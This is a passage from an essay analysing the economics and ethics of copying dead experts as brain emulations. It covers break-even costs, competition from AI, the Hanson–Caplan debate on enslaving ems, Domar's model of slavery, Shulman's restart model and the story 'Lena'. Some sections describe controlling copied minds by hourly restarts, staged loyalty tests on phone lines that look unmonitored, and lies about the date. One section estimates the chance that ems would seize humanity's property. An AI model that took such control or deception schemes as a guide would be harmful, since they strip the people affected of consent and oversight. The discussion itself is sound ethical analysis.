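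number of copies × years worked = $100,000 / $20 = 5,000 copy-years.

The firm could run 5,000 copies for one year or 500 copies for ten.

The $20 is the difference between Vik and the best alternative. A copy of her might do $30,000 worth of inspections a year, but if another worker could do $29,980 worth at the same running cost, using the copy adds only $20. If the other worker is just as good, no number of copies repays the $100,000. If the other worker is better, every extra copy of Vik increases the loss.

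The firm wanted forty copies. At an advantage of $20 a year each, they would take 125 years to repay the cost. Repaying it in five years would require an advantage of $500 a year per copy. A small trade such as dam inspection therefore needs a much larger advantage per copy than a big one.

Frequent failures would raise the break-even point. If 70 per cent of attempts fail, as on the mailing list, and each attempt costs $100,000, the firm needs 3.3 attempts on average. The expected cost rises to about $333,000 and the break-even point to nearly 17,000 copy-years. Even these figures assume that each attempt has an independent chance of working, which is wrong if the archive lacks what the firm needs.

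How long the advantage lasts also matters. If it halves every year because rival workers keep improving, each copy earns an extra $20 in the first year, $10 in the second and $5 in the third, and the total never reaches $40. The firm would then need more than 2,500 copies from the start to repay the cost. Five hundred copies, which would have repaid it in ten years with a steady advantage, would bring in less than $20,000 in total.

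For a brain scan, $100,000 is much too low. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain: $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion to pay people to check the software's tracing. That is roughly $100 to $300 a neuron. At the same rate, mapping a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, would cost between $9 trillion and $26 trillion.

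*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost of mapping a neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030, and gives a budget of $100 billion for mapping a whole human brain. At $20 per copy-year, repaying that would take five billion copy-years, and the money would buy only a map of the wiring. Until scanning gets far cheaper, emulation makes commercial sense only for an enormous trade or for somebody with a very large advantage. This applies to living and dead candidates alike, and it strengthens the case for making very few templates.

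### Competition from living experts

A destructive scan would kill a living expert, which gives employers a reason to choose a frozen one. If the persona is built from records instead, a living expert has the advantage because she can help test it. Suppose the firm builds one persona of Vik and another of a living inspector named Okafor. It can play both personas a recording of a gate and then ask Okafor what she hears. If her persona disagrees with her, the builders can ask why and correct it. They can test Vik's persona only against decisions in her archive, and they cannot use any report they keep back for testing to build it.

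Okafor will also learn about next year's gates, while Vik's copies would need retraining. The cost of that retraining, spread over only forty copies, could easily exceed Vik's advantage.

Living experts may also be willing. In the 2012 talk, Hanson said an emulation might do a job for you "if you give it enough reason to". A volunteer's copy would remember agreeing to the work and might expect a share of the earnings to go to the original or the original's family, but a copy of Vik would wake up without having agreed to anything. The firm could try to edit out her objections, but starting with someone who had no objections would be cheaper.

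The contract lawyer argument, that a few volunteers are enough for a whole trade, makes this problem worse for the dead. If one good living inspector in a thousand would agree to be copied, a firm has little reason to copy an unwilling dead one.

Demand for the dead would return if the living collectively refused to volunteer, or if the law banned fatal scans of volunteers but allowed scans of the dead. Such a ban seems quite likely, since it would resemble existing laws against killing people who consent. But people could still agree to be scanned after a natural death, which would give employers dead workers who had consented.

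### AI came first

Hanson expected emulation to come before human-level AI because he thought it would be easier. In the 1994 essay, he compared uploading to porting software, which means moving an existing program to a new kind of computer. Programmers can port a program without understanding how it works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers who could model individual brain cells might copy a whole mind without knowing how it thinks. He argued that they would have to understand intelligence itself to write an AI from scratch.

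He based this on nine years of AI research and said that many of his colleagues disagreed. In a footnote, Hanson made an exception for a slow AI that did not deal much with the physical world, such as "an A.I. contract lawyer". He thought the hardware of 1994 might already be good enough for that. If somebody had known how to write such a program, it might have replaced the lawyer whose copies drive down wages in the main text.

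*The Age of Em* keeps the same order of events. Hanson expected AI to be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrived, which would leave a substantial period of high demand for emulations' labour. The novelist David Brin pointed out in the Alcor magazine that this makes the scenario easy to falsify, because it fails if another route to AI reaches human-level ability first.

By late 2026 AI was far ahead. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem had been open for about ninety years. OpenAI's system proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. It also produced a version of the proof that a computer can check.

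Copying was central to the system. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents running at the same time on one internal model. They worked in groups and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and staff passed the most useful ideas between groups. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. This looks a lot like Hanson's economy, in which copies of one mind fill a whole research department, except that the model was not a reconstruction of any particular person, so OpenAI did not need to scan anyone or find out what any expert would charge.

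OpenAI told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, that would be about $17 per agent-hour. The real hourly cost was probably higher, because OpenAI moved many of the agents from other problems partway through. Even so, no employer could hire thousands of research mathematicians for a few days at close to that rate.

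The template also improved during the job. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August, started the agents on 1 September, and switched them to a further trained version when one became available. A rival that improves within a week makes it hard to recover the cost of a reconstruction. Vik's template can improve too, but only if somebody pays to train it.

Computers can check mathematical proofs unusually easily, so an AI's success at proofs is weaker evidence that it could judge a spillway gate by its sound. In 1994 Hanson thought that human brains were especially good at dealing with the physical world, so uploads might keep physical work for longer. But a copy of Vik would need microphones and some sort of body to inspect a dam. An ordinary AI could use the same equipment, so poor robots would limit both.

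AI might also lead to emulation sooner by speeding up brain research, but copied workers would then have to compete with the AI that helped build them. Hanson himself wrote that the upload era would end once human-level AI ran on competitively priced hardware.

### Where a dead person might still have an edge

Some customers want a particular person, as the fans of a dead singer do. No other worker can then substitute for that person, so the advantage per copy can be large. If clients would pay an extra $10,000 a year for each copy doing inspections in Vik's name and voice, ten copies would repay a $100,000 reconstruction in a year. But the clients would be paying for something they recognise, so an ordinary AI using a persona that sounded like Vik might satisfy them.

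Vik may also have known things about old dams that nobody wrote down. Perhaps the drawings for one dam show a drain that the builders never installed, and she found this out in 1994. A copy who knew this could prevent a million-dollar mistake, which would pay for ten reconstructions. But if the knowledge existed only in her brain, a reconstruction from her emails would not contain it.

If the knowledge did leave traces, the firm may not need a reconstruction of Vik to use it. If her site recordings captured the sound of each gate, and the repair records show which gates later failed, a general model could learn to predict failures from the sounds. Modelling Vik would help only where the records can't be interpreted without knowing her character. For example, her colleagues might have known that when she called a gate "acceptable" she was worried about it.

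General models may already absorb some expertise in this way. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related equations, had put drafts of his work into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work before its release, but could not rule out that de-identified data from his use of its products had helped improve its models. Whether or not this happened, a company can benefit from an expert's records without building a model of the expert.

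The dead might also be cheaper. Suppose Okafor wants $30 a year for each copy of her, while Vik's heirs will accept $5, and a copy of Vik produces $10 less in output a year. The firm saves $25 in fees and loses $10 in output, so it gains $15 a year per copy by using the worse inspector. A $100,000 reconstruction would then break even after about 6,700 copy-years.

This advantage would come entirely from Vik's weaker bargaining position, and it could disappear quickly. If the two models cost the same to build, Okafor could win the work back by asking for less than $15. A general model that imitates neither woman might need no likeness fee. If the law let Vik's heirs refuse, they could hold out for as much as Okafor does, but if it let the firm use Vik for free, Okafor would have to accept less than $10 a year per copy to compete.

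## Hanson and Caplan on whether copied workers would be slaves

A firm that could run Vik's copies without paying her heirs might also want to own the copies. In 2016 Hanson and his colleague Bryan Caplan debated whether employers would enslave copied workers. Part of Hanson's case depends on his assumption that the originals would be living volunteers.

### The argument over pain

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson noted that employers in advanced industrial jobs hardly ever hurt their workers. He took this as a sign that pain is a poor motivator and would seldom be useful with ems. In his first critique on Econlib that June, Caplan explained it more simply by saying that a free worker would quit if her boss hurt her, which a slave cannot do. Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they were slow to produce a bomb, and Caplan thought the fear had worked. He also asked why anyone who could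 copy a few people out of billions would not choose the most "robot-like", meaning humble workaholics who serve without complaint.

Hanson replied that most people in history have not been slaves, even where competition was strong, and that Soviet and Nazi slaves were not known for their productivity. He said research on motivation finds that threats of pain are useful only for the most routine physical jobs. Caplan answered in a second Econlib post that this research covers workers who are free to leave. He thought torture would get more out of the world's most productive people if they could not leave. He said the Soviet and Nazi camps had produced little because their main purpose was to crush enemies.

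The Soviet bomb is weak evidence for this. American physicists had already built one without anyone threatening to shoot them, and the Soviet scientists worked from stolen American designs.

Caplan's argument about information was more persuasive. Slave owners often used rewards as well as punishments, and he argued that this was because they didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90 per cent of the workforce. If he knew how much each slave could do, he could set targets just within reach and would seldom have to punish anyone.

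### Four ways to control a slave

Caplan told Hanson to read the literature on the economics of slavery. Hanson did, and summarised it in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He starts from the three rights to control a person's pain, actions and income. A slave is someone whose owner holds all three, but owners have used them in four ways, which Hanson calls packages.

Under full control, the owner dictates each action and enforces it by threatening pain, as on a galley or in a cotton field. Under mixed control, slaves decide many details of their work, rarely suffer pain, and keep some income or gain status. Owners used mixed control for domestic slaves, for slaves who could easily escape or sabotage the work, and for jobs that need attention or creativity. Under the debt package, slaves owe a fixed sum or a share of their income but mostly choose their own job and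 home. This arrangement was common in the cities of the US South. Under ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the slave or to the slave's associates.

Hanson expected most em jobs to be too complex for full control. In dam inspection, for example, a supervisor cannot hear what Vik hears in a gate, so a resentful copy could pass a bad gate and nobody would know until it failed. Mixed control and debt suit such jobs better, but Hanson thought employers could get nearly all the benefit of either without slavery, which damages motivation. He allowed that full control would probably still be profitable in a few parts of a large em economy.

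Bradley Hansen's *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) corrected some of Hanson's history. Hanson had put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population of the US South, but Hansen put them at at least 25 per cent in Tennessee and as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina. Hanson had also suggested that owners might have kept slaves under full control because poor credit markets prevented them from turning slaves into debtors, but Hansen pointed out that credit markets for buying slaves were well developed. That leaves the explanation Hanson preferred, that full control was especially productive on plantations. Where the work suited slavery, more than half of a population could evidently be enslaved, so its rarity elsewhere is not very reassuring.

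### Test copies

Caplan set out his full argument in July. He claimed that a large majority of ems, though not all, would effectively be slaves, with "little human personality". He argued that most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not treat them as human. People would at first decide whose brain to copy and what conditions the copy woke up in, and without moral or legal barriers they would follow their own interests. The only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves would be ignorance of their ability, which copying removes. He did not expect things to improve later, because kindness to ems would cost more as their economy grew, and docile workers would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

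His method for measuring ability is to make a few dozen copies, threaten their lives and see what they achieve. Suppose Vik's firm runs thirty test copies for a month and each inspects at least eleven gates a day. The firm can then demand eleven a day from every later copy and punish any that falls short.

This works for the number of inspections but not for their quality. A frightened copy could reach eleven inspections by listening less carefully, and the firm might not learn about a missed fault until years later. Test copies would make threats much more effective in jobs where the employer can check the output immediately. Contract drafting falls in between, since a client can see that a contract is finished but may not find a missing clause until there is a lawsuit.

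### Whether owners would want docile workers

Much of the disagreement was about how docile ems would be. Caplan checked five random pages of Hanson's book and judged it 80 per cent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson recounted and got 63 per cent, which would fall to 31 per cent if Caplan stopped assuming that ems were robot-like.

Hanson had found no data on how much slave owners valued docility. Psychologists class docility as part of passivity, which is associated mostly with neuroticism and to some extent with agreeableness. Of those two traits, only agreeableness seems to help in most jobs. Slave prices in the US South were higher for men and for those with artisan skills. But Hanson's summary also lists a guarantee that the slave would not run away, which looks like a demand for some kind of obedience. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on his blog Bet On It, Caplan added that owners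 sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" because docile slaves were cheaper to control.

Hanson replied on 28 July in an addition to the blog post *My Caplan Turing Test*. He argued that docility would be a high priority only if ems rebelled often and at great cost. Employers also want people who take the initiative and think carefully, and he did not think extremely docile people would do this well. He concluded that slaves would be at a disadvantage against free workers if they rebelled often or if they were extremely docile.

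The earlier example of two inspectors shows roughly what this depends on. One checks eleven gates a day and the other ten, each on $16 of hardware. If the better inspector is defiant and the other is docile, the docile one gets the work only if controlling the defiant one costs more than $1.60 a day. Caplan's argument therefore holds only if docile people are almost as good as the best or rebels are expensive to manage.

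Fear of revolt might give owners another reason to prefer docile ems, even if a docile inspector were slightly worse at the job. Caplan calculated in his first critique that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over one human year would be about 40 per cent, because fast ems would go through so many generations.

### One slave is enough

In his summary of the literature, Hanson made a concession that is especially important for the dead. If the law allows slavery and even one productive em becomes a slave, "copies of it could fill a whole slave sector". The outcome would then depend on employers' demand for slave labor, and the number of people who fall into slavery would hardly matter.

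The concession weakens Hanson's appeal to history. By his own account, most slaves were captives of war, and slave populations usually shrank between wars because interest rates were too high to justify raising children. Slavery was therefore rare partly because slaves were hard to obtain, a limit that would not apply to an owner who could copy them from a template.

The sector could also start with a theft. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole one copy of an upload could make millions of copies and torture them all into slave labour. The torture would leave no physical evidence. He expected uploads to become somewhat paranoid about security. They might prefer physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct if anyone breaks in, and they might refuse to travel as data without strong cryptography. In *The Age of Em*, most ems still fear this kind of theft.

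Vik cannot take any of these precautions. Her archive is on a company server, and anyone who helps build her model might be able to leave with the finished template.

### Workers who never volunteered

Hanson's best point about the start of the em era was that the first scans would destroy the brain. He argued in *Caplan Debate Status* that the people scanned would therefore either expect decent treatment for their ems or be killed against their will. Vik is already dead, so the firm does not have to persuade her or kill her.

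Some of Hanson's other safeguards also assume that ems control their own affairs. He argued that a poor em could avoid slavery by running more slowly, which would reduce its hardware costs. Vik's copies could do that only if the firm or the law let them set their own speed. Ransom would also work badly. When a family bought a slave's freedom, the owner lost the slave, but if Vik's sister bought all forty copies, the firm could start forty more.

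Hanson thought debt would be good enough for most jobs. Suppose the firm charges the $100,000 cost of reconstructing Vik to her forty copies, or $2,500 each. If a copy earns $2.05 an hour, like the lawyer in the earlier example, and spends $2 of it on hardware, she has $100 left after 2,000 hours of work. At 4 per cent interest, she owes $100 a year in interest alone, so the debt never shrinks. Hanson says that most slavery today takes the form of debt bondage. He does not strongly object to the milder packages when people choose them freely, but Vik's copies would start their lives owing the money.

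His argument about complex work holds here too, because it is about the job and not how the worker came to do it. The firm would still need a copy who listens carefully, which is a reason not to terrorise her. But a firm working from records might be able to get both careful work and obedience. Caplan's employers would have to find an expert who was already docile. Many different minds would fit Vik's archive, so the builders could generate several and keep the most obedient one that still found the faulty gates.

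### Why ownership may not pay

Another argument for Hanson's conclusion does not need volunteers. The economist Evsey Domar put it forward in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), a paper that he published the next year as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*. An employer gains the value of a free worker's output minus her wage. An owner gains the value of a slave's output minus her upkeep. The owner therefore does better by switching to free labour only if

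*P*f − *P*s > *W*f − *W*s

where *P*f and *P*s are the output of a free worker and a slave, *W*f is the free worker's wage and *W*s is the slave's upkeep.

Suppose a contract lawyer produces $60 worth of work an hour, competition has pushed her wage up to $60, and she could live on $2. An employer would make nothing from hiring her, but an owner would make $58 an hour, and owning her would remain worthwhile unless slavery cut her output by 97 per cent. If copying reduced both the value of the work and the wage to $2.05, the owner's advantage would fall to 5 cents an hour, and a 3 per cent drop in output would wipe it out. Even the 5 cents is not really profit, because in the earlier example it repaid the cost of training, which an owner would also have to cover.

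Owners would have to pay for guards and monitoring out of the same 5 cents. Hanson told io9 that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. Domar had reached the same conclusion about crowded farming societies, where slaves become so numerous that owning them is pointless and "they become free provided they stay poor".

Domar's main example was Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Conquest had opened up so much land that landlords had to compete for scarce peasants and could not make a living from owning land, so the state took away the peasants' right to move. But scarce labour does not always lead to serfdom. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) cites historians who argued that serfdom declined when the Black Death made labour scarcer. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little value in that case,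 and said that serfdom also requires a government willing to impose it.

This is less of a problem when applying his argument to copies, because copying makes labour abundant. But slavery might survive without a clear profit. Domar thought owners might keep slaves for prestige, or because slaves were more reliable than hired workers.

Laws that raise wages could also make slavery profitable again. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, another Overcoming Bias post, applies this reasoning to ems. If the minimum wage were $15 an hour and upkeep cost $2, an owner would save $13 for every hour a slave worked in place of a free em. A government that set a minimum wage without enforcing a ban on slavery could make some copies worse off.

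### The value of the template

In Domar's crowded society, land becomes the valuable thing to own, while with copied workers it may be a scarce template. Suppose only copies made from Vik's template can hear a failing gate, and dam owners will pay $50 an hour for each copy. If hardware costs $2 an hour per copy, forty copies working 2,000 hours a year each would bring in $3.84 million after hardware costs.

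The firm can collect this without owning the copies. Control over copying would be worth far more to the firm than the power to hurt anyone. Suppose a court freed all forty copies but let the firm keep the template. The firm could soon replace any copy who asked for $40 an hour with a new one who had not yet thought of asking. It would be at risk only if a freed copy could copy herself and set up a rival business.

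Domar explains in a note why slave breeders could do so well. Buyers paid close to the value of everything a slave would produce, and the price stayed high because people cannot have children fast enough to meet demand. Copies can be made without that delay, so competing sellers would push the price of another copy down to roughly the cost of starting it. Only a seller who controlled the template and limited the number of copies could keep the price up. Pirates would therefore gain more by stealing Vik's template than by stealing the template of a lawyer whose copies ten rival firms already offer.

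### Workers who like it

In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom raises the possibility that legal freedom would make little practical difference to workers whom employers had selected for not wanting it. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, he suggests that artificial minds might be much like slaves without literally being slaves, and that selection might favour those who like it. He is unsure whether emulations would be happy to work all the time. Selecting people who enjoy work might help, as might freedom from injury, but it is not clear that happiness makes anyone more productive.

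One commenter on the summary called it fanciful to select people who would give everything to an employer, and another comment pointed out that workers near subsistence have little to give. A third suggested that it would be easy to find people who would agree to be copied on almost any terms, such as egoists who do not care what happens to their copies. But the copy would also be an egoist and would care very much about its own treatment. An employer who wants contented workers needs people who would be content in the copy's position, and they are probably rarer than people who would agree to be copied. Whether it would be wrong to create even a contented servant is a separate question.

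### What the law could do

Ten years before the dispute with Caplan, Hanson argued with the bioethicist James Hughes about political protection for uploads. In his book *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes had called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson protested that the scenario was a forecast, not a recommendation. Their emails appeared as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007).

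Hughes wanted to limit how many copies uploads could make, cap the working week at 50 hours, and have collective bargaining laws reserve at least 30 per cent of each upload's processing time for its own unpaid interests. If hardware costs $2 an hour, that last rule would raise the hardware cost of each working hour to about $2.86. He also wanted to ban drugs and chips that make workers loyal, as governments once banned serfdom. Such a ban would not stop an employer from copying a naturally docile person or choosing the most obedient of several reconstructions.

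Hanson answered that the law could raise wages far above the cost of an upload only by preventing most uploads from existing. Hughes agreed, and compared this to laws that send children to school instead of work, which reduce the economic incentive to have children. They disagreed about whether preventing those uploads would be a loss. Hanson thinks it is good to create lives worth living, while Hughes thinks that only people who already exist have rights. On Hughes's view, a law against making a forty-first copy of Vik would wrong nobody, but the forty already running would be entitled to protection.

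Hidden copies would again make enforcement difficult. Hanson pointed out to Hughes that an employer who secretly ran copies of himself could presumably count on them not to report him. Inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently, and no country could stay outside the system. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance, but he hoped technology would make enforcement cheaper, as cameras can catch more speeding drivers than police cars can. Copies of Vik would have more reason to complain than an employer's copies of himself, but they would need a way to reach someone outside the firm.

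Copied workers would also need political representation. Hanson asked whether a large family of copies should count as one rich person or many poor ones. Hughes found the question troubling and suggested a legislature with two houses, one based on personalities and the other on bodies. If the law counted them as people, Vik's copies would have one vote in the first house and perhaps forty in the second.

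Living people might have a selfish reason to include uploads in society. In his 1994 essay, Hanson observed that segregated groups, including slaves, have often rebelled, while people with friends and business partners throughout society seldom do. He thought treating uploads as property would be especially unwise.

### If the copies can feel

Caplan's forecast did not worry him, because he doubts that ems would be conscious. He wrote that they would feel no more pain than "paper in a paper-shredder" and that humans would be fabulously rich. He expected people to treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in a video game. As evidence, he cited *Twilight Zone* episodes in which people's attitudes change as soon as they learn that someone who looks human is a machine.

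If Caplan is wrong and ems are conscious, his forecast could still come true, because it requires only that most people do not see ems as human. An enormous number of people would then work under threat of torture for owners who saw nothing wrong with it. Since sympathy would do little to restrain the owners, the copies' main protection would be that coercion is inefficient, as Hanson claims, and that owning workers stops being profitable, as Domar claims.

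Hanson told io9 that an emulation could argue as well as the original that it was conscious and deserved moral consideration, so asking the copies would not settle the question. One Econlib reader asked Caplan why emulations would be perfect substitutes for human minds but lack consciousness. Another proposed that engineers keep the intellect and remove the self-awareness. Hanson replied in the comments that nobody knows of a part of the brain they could remove to do this while keeping the rest working.

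The dead might get more sympathy than other ems. Caplan thinks owners treated domestic slaves better than field slaves because people sympathize more with those they see every day. Vik's colleagues saw her for years, and they might object if they heard her voice begging a supervisor for a rest. A firm that expected this could change the copies' name and voice without making them worse at inspecting dams.

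## Workers restarted from a saved state: Shulman's model and the story "Lena"

A firm that holds Vik's template can stop any copy whenever it likes and start again from the saved file. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that constant restarting would make emulations several times more productive for their employers, and that emulations who did not object to deletion would replace those who did.

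### Saving the best hour of the day

People work at very different speeds depending on how tired, distracted or bored they are, and they produce nothing while asleep. In Shulman's model, an employer regularly saves an emulation's state and keeps the one from when it worked best. When a short task arrives, the employer starts a copy from that state, lets it finish and deletes it, which frees the computer for another copy. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour.

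In an invented example, an ordinary copy of Vik works eight hours in twenty-four and averages 70 per cent of her best pace. Hardware at $2 an hour costs $48 a day, which buys the equivalent of 5.6 hours at her best pace, or about $8.60 each. If the firm instead restarts her every hour from a state saved on a morning when she was rested and interested, it loses no time to rest or slower work, and the same computer yields 24 of those hours at $2 each. A firm with forty computers would start and delete about 350,000 copies of Vik a year this way.

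A fresh copy, however, knows nothing about the job and would spend part of the hour learning about it. Shulman proposes taking another snapshot once a copy has learned what the task requires. One Vik could spend ten hours reading a dam's drawings and repair history, and the firm could then start a separate copy from that point for each gate. But each copy would hear only one gate, so if the warning sign is a slight change across three gates, somebody has to compare the copies' notes and know what to look for.

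### Training thousands and keeping the best

Shulman expected the larger benefit to come from improvements that build on one another. An employer could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them all, make the next template from the best performers and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman thought most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help, and the employer could delete the failures.

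Suppose one round of training runs a thousand copies for a hundred hours each, costs $200,000 and makes the template 2 per cent more productive. Ten rounds cost $2 million and raise output by about 22 per cent, so the same work needs 18 per cent less hardware. With forty computers running all year, this saves about $126,000 a year, and the training takes sixteen years to pay off. With ten thousand computers, it pays off in less than a month. Dam inspection is probably too small a trade to justify the training, but contract law would be well suited to it.

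The method also needs a good test. Vik's firm could play its copies old recordings of gates that later failed or held. But in a batch of a thousand, the top scorer's result will be partly due to luck, so the firm would have to retest that copy before building on it.

Shulman applies the same approach to loyalty. Every copy starts with the motives of its template, so an employer can learn about all the copies by examining some. He suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. The firm might leave a copy of Vik alone with a phone line that looks unmonitored and see whether she calls her sister. It could repeat this a thousand times with small changes, and no copy would remember the earlier attempts. A copy's loyalties may shift as it gains experience, which gives the employer another reason to delete it early.

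### Why a small advantage is enough

Shulman adopts Hanson's argument that copying drives wages down to the cost of hardware. At that wage, a copy who is slightly less productive than her competitors can lose both her customers and the computer she runs on.

A copy might produce $2 of work an hour on a computer that rents for $2 an hour. If another lineage, meaning all the copies descended from one template, produces 5 per cent more, each of its copies can pay $2.10 for the same computer. Its owner keeps making copies until their demand raises the rent to $2.10. The first copy still earns $2, so it can no longer pay to run. Today, a person who works 5 per cent slower than a colleague might earn a little less but can still buy food.

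Restarting gives an advantage much larger than 5 per cent, so Shulman expected an unregulated market to fill with what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Like Hanson, he doubted that one country's laws would prevent this. A superorganism could also take risks that other people would refuse. If a war destroyed 90 per cent of its members, it could replace them from the saved state once it had new hardware.

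### Copies who accept deletion, and one nobody asked

Shulman gives several reasons why a person might accept this life. People who agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological connection matters, rather than identity as such, might see deletion and a restart as no worse than forgetting a party, much as Hanson's copies see the loss of their hardware. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. Others may think deletion is death and accept it anyway, like a soldier willing to die for her country. Shulman thought such a soldier might be willing to die a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

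The survey question is easier than the one a restarted worker faces, because the traveller who steps out of the machine remembers everything up to departure, while no later copy remembers the deleted copy's last hour.

Nobody knows what Vik thought of any of this. Shulman's method works best with willing copies, because unwilling ones would prefer to escape and guarding them reduces the gain. But Vik can object to deletion only if she knows about it. The firm could avoid needing her agreement by starting her on what she takes to be an ordinary Tuesday, giving her a recording to listen to and switching her off an hour later.

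Restarting also erases grievances. A worker whose employer treats her badly for a year learns whom to distrust and may find allies. A copy of Vik would have an hour to understand her situation, and restarting would erase whatever she had worked out.

The firm still would not have a superorganism in Shulman's sense, because the copies in his model share the group's goals. They would, for example, avoid multiplying too fast, which would keep up the price of their work without patents or copyright. Copies of Vik might agree with one another, but they would have no reason to share the firm's goals, so the firm would still need security measures and legal protection.

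### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He agreed that all the workers in some range of tasks might be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that these copies would find it a bit easier to cooperate. But he saw no reason to expect much more unity than that on larger scales.

His strongest objection was that a workforce of only brief copies from a single template would innovate much less. Copies who work for longer adapt to different tasks, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. If one Vik spends three years on concrete dams and another spends three on earth dams, the firm can't combine their expertise in one worker. A single Vik who is fairly good at both may do worse than two specialists.

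He also doubted that employers could increase loyalty without losing something else. Genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted people to loyal teams, so making them even more loyal might reduce other traits, such as mental agility. Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains Shulman described at lower cost. Emulations could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, including that it ends when the copy can no longer pay to run. Employers would select to some extent for people who accept such deals peacefully, but would not need them to be devoted.

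That works for a volunteer. Vik never agreed to anything, though the firm could ask her first copy. Suppose she has a 2 per cent chance of accepting the terms each time she is asked. If the firm restarts her and asks a hundred times, varying the wording so that the answers differ, the chance of at least one yes is about 87 per cent. The firm can then save the copy who agreed as the new template, and every later copy will remember having consented. This formally meets Hanson's condition, but the contract means little because the firm can erase every refusal.

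A commenter on Hanson's post questioned whether a superorganism would want the frozen dead, arguing that anyone selfish enough to put their own preservation before the welfare of large numbers of people could not be loyal to it. That seems a harsh judgment of cryonics patients' character. Still, unless the employer plans to deceive them, people who arranged to be frozen in the hope of revival are an odd choice for a job that ends in deletion every hour.

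### "Lena"

The short story "Lena" (2021), by the British programmer and novelist who publishes as qntm, is about a template whose users lie to it. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of what would happen, but it is a useful thought experiment because it follows one saved mind for decades, which Shulman's short paper does not.

The story is written as an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, the first scan of a human brain that can run on a computer. The scan was made in 2031 from the brain of a neurology graduate named Miguel Acevedo Álvarez. Acevedo loses control of the scan in court. He comes to regard being uploaded as the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted. The copies go on working after his death, for a combined total of billions of years as they experience them.

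The title "Lena" refers to Lena Forsén, whose photograph in a 1972 issue of *Playboy* became a standard test picture for image-processing researchers. A reader explained in *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, that researchers used it without her consent and later against her explicit wishes. Another reader thought of Henrietta Lacks, who never agreed to the use of her cancer cells, which laboratories kept growing for decades after her death.

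Users of the scan experiment on copies to find out how to make them cooperate. The best method is to tell a copy that the year is 2033 and that the original Acevedo is still alive, both of which are lies. News of his death "provokes dismay, withdrawal, and a reluctance to cooperate". Users also have standard procedures for securing cooperation, with names such as "red-washing", which some readers take to mean torture. On suitable work, a copy of Acevedo spends 99.4 per cent of its running time on the job. It does menial work hesitantly and eventually revolts, much sooner than scans made for such work, which "remain relatively docile for thousands of hours".

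A reader in stickynotememo's Hacker News thread *Lena by qntm (2021)* pointed out that the users seem to repeat these procedures every time they start an upload, when they could do them once and save the result. Shulman's method would do that. If persuasion takes 36 minutes, it uses 0.6 per cent of a hundred-hour run, which would match the figure in the story, but more than half of a one-hour run. Saving the copy after persuasion cuts the persuasion time per run to almost nothing. Hourly restarts would also prevent the revolt, since no copy would run long enough to revolt.

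Even with a saved copy, the lie also becomes harder to maintain as the work becomes more up to date. If Vik believes that she is alive and that this is an ordinary week, a dam built after her death or an instrument she has never seen would give her grounds for suspicion. At some point the firm has to choose between a contented copy with old knowledge and a better-informed one who knows that she is dead.

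### What qntm meant by it

Many early readers discussed whether uploading was possible or what it would be like. In January 2022 qntm responded with the essay "'Lena' isn't about uploading", which describes the story as a capitalist ideal in which "all of the humanity of your workforce is abstracted away behind an API". An API lets one program send requests to another, so the employer sees only tasks going in and results coming out, and loses sight of pensions, lunch breaks and eventually pay. The essay is about how businesses treat living workers now. A reader quoted in the MetaFilter discussion found it funny that an author would insist on the correct reading. Another replied with a comment in which qntm said that readers can have an opinion of what a thing is about, "but I do too."

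This limits how much readers should infer from the story's details. qntm chose them for what they show about employment, and probably included the repeated persuasion because it is horrifying, whether or not an engineer would do it that way.

The comparison with living workers also has a limit, as a reader in stickynotememo's thread pointed out. Even a warehouse worker whose rights nobody recognises can walk away, protest or smash the equipment, but Acevedo's copies have no body to leave with. The story most closely resembles Vik's case in this respect and in the court's decision that the person whose mind it was has no say, although Acevedo, unlike Vik, lived long enough to ask for one.

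### A template that ages

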